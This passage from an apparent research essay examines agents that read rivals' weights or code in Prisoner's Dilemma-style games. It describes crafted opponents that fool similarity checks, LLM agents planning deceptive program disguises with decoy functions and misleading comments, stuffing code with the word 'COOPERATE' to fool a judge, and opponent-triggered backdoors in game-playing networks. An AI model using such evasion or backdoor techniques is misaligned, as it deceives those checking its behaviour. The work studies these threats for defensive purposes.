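The host could also fix the signal by comparing the networks on the values they will actually receive. Starting from 0, it would look for a number *d* that equals the average gap between the two networks when both receive *d* plus noise. The crafted opponent behaves like a copy when *d* is 0, so the host would report 0 and the opponent would end up cooperating. For an opponent that always defects, the gap is simply the victim's level of cooperation, so

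d = 0.95 − d,

which gives *d* = 0.475. This opponent earns −5 × 0.525 = −2.63, far less than the −1.2 of an honest copy. With the matched signal, every 0.1 of extra difference costs an opponent 0.3. The victim could also afford to react much more gently, since deviations of this kind would not pay unless its cooperation lasted beyond *y* = 4.

The signal in the experiments had another weakness, because the 50 sampled inputs were fixed and each combined one value of *y* with one set of task inputs. An opponent could in principle match the victim at those 50 points and defect everywhere else. The measured difference would be 0, but against the victim in this example, the opponent would earn −0.25 and the victim −5.95. The opponent's network would need to change its output sharply between nearly identical signals, and ordinary training may never produce such a network. A host could block the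 attack by drawing new samples after both players have submitted.

### Learners that predict each other

In another experiment, *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) gave agents much more information about their rivals, letting each predict exactly how the other would act against it. The payoffs were ten times those of the ordinary dilemma with G = 3, so mutual cooperation was worth 30 and mutual defection 10.

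Each agent has four probabilities: the chance that it predicts its rival before acting, and its chances of cooperating when it makes no prediction, when it predicts cooperation and when it predicts defection. The chance that an agent acts without predicting is always at least 1 in 1,000, which keeps the predictions from going on forever. The agents play a single round, adjust their probabilities and play again.

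Agents that simply followed the gradient of their own payoff learned to defect. Hutter then tried *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), in which an agent takes into account how its rival will learn. Agent A chooses its parameters θ_A to increase

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η∇V_B).

V_A and V_B are the payoffs of agents A and B, and θ_B denotes B's current parameters. The term η∇V_B is the step A expects B to take next to raise B's own payoff, where η is the assumed step size. Because B's step depends on A's parameters, A can benefit from making cooperation more attractive to B.

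Almost all of the 100 runs ended in mutual cooperation when η was about three times the rival's true learning rate. When η equaled that rate, payoffs averaged about 29 out of 30. A related method, Stable Opponent Shaping, gave similar results.

Hutter also started ordinary learners close to a good conditional strategy, with a 95% chance of predicting the rival and a 95% chance of returning predicted cooperation. They cooperated at first, but cooperation declined after a few hundred steps. Against a rival that nearly always reciprocates, an agent does slightly better by cooperating without checking, because checking sometimes sets off retaliation. So the agents checked less often, which removed their rivals' reason to cooperate. Agents that read weights might also learn to check less if they trained mainly with honest partners, which would make them easier to exploit.

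Looking further ahead did not always help an agent. In the game of chicken, two players drive towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve, but both do very badly if neither does. A LOLA agent with η = 3 averaged 33 points against one with η = 1, which averaged 9.8. An agent that looked even further ahead, with η = 10, got nothing against one with η = 1.

LOLA was less reliable with larger networks. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* tested it in the high-dimensional dilemma without pretraining, using 128 combinations of settings. With the two combinations that were best at producing lasting cooperation, cooperation survived later turn-by-turn training in about 60% of 20 further runs. Payoffs in these successful runs averaged about −4.3, so the networks cooperated only a little.

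None of Hutter's agents could deceive its rival, because every prediction gave the other agent's true probability of cooperating. In the terms used for readers, *f* = 0 by construction. The experiment shows that agents with perfect information can learn to cooperate conditionally, but a network that has to estimate its rival's behaviour from thousands of weights has a harder task.

### Language models that write and read programs

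Code is easier to read than weights, and language models can write it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well language models predict what a program will do. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models were worse at judging programs that act at random. Nobody had written the strategies to mislead a reader, and newer models may well score higher.

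In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players. Each program received its rival's current code as input and could analyse it during play. A match lasted ten rounds, after which each model received its rival's code and the results and wrote a new program. The researchers ran ten series of ten matches for each pairing of agents. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can take their own coins or hurt their rival by taking the rival's coins.

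The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some that they could mislead their opponents when it helped. Another language model, GPT-4o, then classified each program's tactics. Only the third group regularly wrote what GPT-4o classed as feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. These agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

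One of these agents planned a disguise for the Coin Game. Its program would simulate the rival's next move while looking like a simple rule that heads for the nearest coin. The plan called for a decoy function that would never affect the outcome, a misleading comment and harmless-sounding names for the functions that did the simulation. The program the model then wrote contains neither the decoy nor the comment, and the loop that simulates the rival is easy to see. The coding instructions had banned comments, which partly explains the difference. The example is clearer evidence of an intention to deceive, under instructions that permitted deception, than of skill at it.

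The programs also analysed their opponents' code less and less after the first match, and came to rely mainly on the history of play. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, simple strategies that copy the opponent's last move work well without reading its code. A one-shot dilemma has no such history, so we can infer little from these results about how the models would do in one.

In a smaller test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. In each of ten matches, two independently written programs played 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated in 305 of their 306 next moves. Some of this cooperation may have been a response to the rival's earlier moves, because the prompt suggested copying those moves as a fallback.

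The prompt also suggested simple ways of judging code, such as counting how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear. A rival could defeat this test by adding unused text that repeats the word "COOPERATE". This would change the verdict without changing how the program acts, so it is the code equivalent of a weight-space adversarial example. The researchers did not test such an opponent.

### Backdoors that an opponent can trigger

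Researchers, including some outside the TrojAI programme, have planted backdoors in networks that play competitive games. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used four contests between simulated bodies, such as sumo wrestling and a race past an opponent. The opponent's own behaviour triggered the backdoor, so an attacker did not have to tamper with the network's inputs. In most tests, the trigger was the opponent standing still for a short time.

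The researchers first trained a policy to lose as quickly as possible. They then combined it with a normal policy, using a rule that made the agent play to lose after the trigger and play to win otherwise. Anyone who inspected the code would notice this rule, so the researchers recorded games in which an agent followed it and trained a new network to imitate that agent. The new network has a memory, which lets it keep playing to lose after the trigger has ended. The table shows how often the new network won.

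| Contest | Clean network | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Backdoored, trigger, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between four-legged bodies | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Race between humanoids | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Humanoid runner against blocker | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Humanoid sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

Without the trigger, the network played about as well as a clean one in every contest except sumo. Further training on 1,000 normal games (last column) weakened the backdoor in three contests but removed it in none. Another 500 rounds of training made almost no difference. Longer triggers generally worked better but were easier for a person to notice.

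Wang and colleagues assumed that users could not find a backdoor in the network's parameters, and did not test a detector that reads weights. Their backdoor harms whoever uses the network, whereas a crafted opponent in the dilemma benefits its owner. The closest parallel is an attacker who gives away a conditional cooperator that contains a backdoor. Players who adopt it would cooperate with any rival that shows the trigger, and the attacker could then enter a defector that shows the trigger. Players would have to inspect their own agents for backdoors as well as their rivals' agents.

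An attacker in this position also has to decide when to use the backdoor. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes a separate network that learns to make this choice. It is trained to maximise the attacker's reward minus a penalty for each step spent on the trigger, so it uses the trigger when it is worth most. The earlier payoff calculations showed that this timing makes a backdoor much harder to deter. But a trigger made of an opponent's moves would not work in a one-shot dilemma.

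### The missing experiment

A short literature search found no experiment in which a crafted or backdoored opponent plays against an agent that reads the opponent's weights, though a more thorough search might find one. The experiment looks feasible with small networks, and a possible design follows.

Each player would submit a network of about 1,000 weights that outputs a probability of cooperating. Its inputs would be a reader's score for the rival and a list of 20 yes-or-no match instructions. An honest network ignores the instructions, cooperating when the score is high and defecting when it is low. The reader would be a separate, public network that scores each submission from its weights, its outputs on test inputs, or both. With a separate reader, no player's network has to take another network of the same size as input.

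Twenty instructions allow 1,048,576 combinations. The experimenters could run a small network on all of them and so know for certain which submissions have a backdoor, while the reader could run only a few. They would then test the reader against several kinds of network:

| Submitted network | How its developer trains it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | To cooperate conditionally, with varied architectures and training settings | Acceptance rate, *a* |
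| Ordinary defector | To defect, without regard to the reader | Acceptance rate when nobody adapts to the reader |
| Crafted defector | To maximise defection plus G times acceptance, using a copy of the reader | False acceptance rate, *f*, of the best one found |
| Backdoored cooperator | To pass the reader and defect on one combination of instructions | Drop in acceptance compared with honest networks |

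The crafted defectors need the most effort, because their developers should search among all networks that defect, using both gradient-based and gradient-free methods. If the reader makes random choices, the experimenters should pick the best crafted defector using one set of draws and measure its acceptance rate on new draws. With 400 new draws, the standard error would be at most 0.025, which is small enough to distinguish an *f* of 0.5 from the limit of 0.6 when G = 3 and *a* = 0.9.

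The reader's owner should then retrain it on the crafted defectors that passed, and the attackers should try again. Several rounds would show whether *f* settles at a low level or returns to a high one each time. Repeating the experiment with 10,000 and 100,000 weights would show whether size favours the attacker, although checking every instruction would take longer.

The experimenters could also give the same networks to a language model, which Crayton tested only on networks not designed to mislead it.
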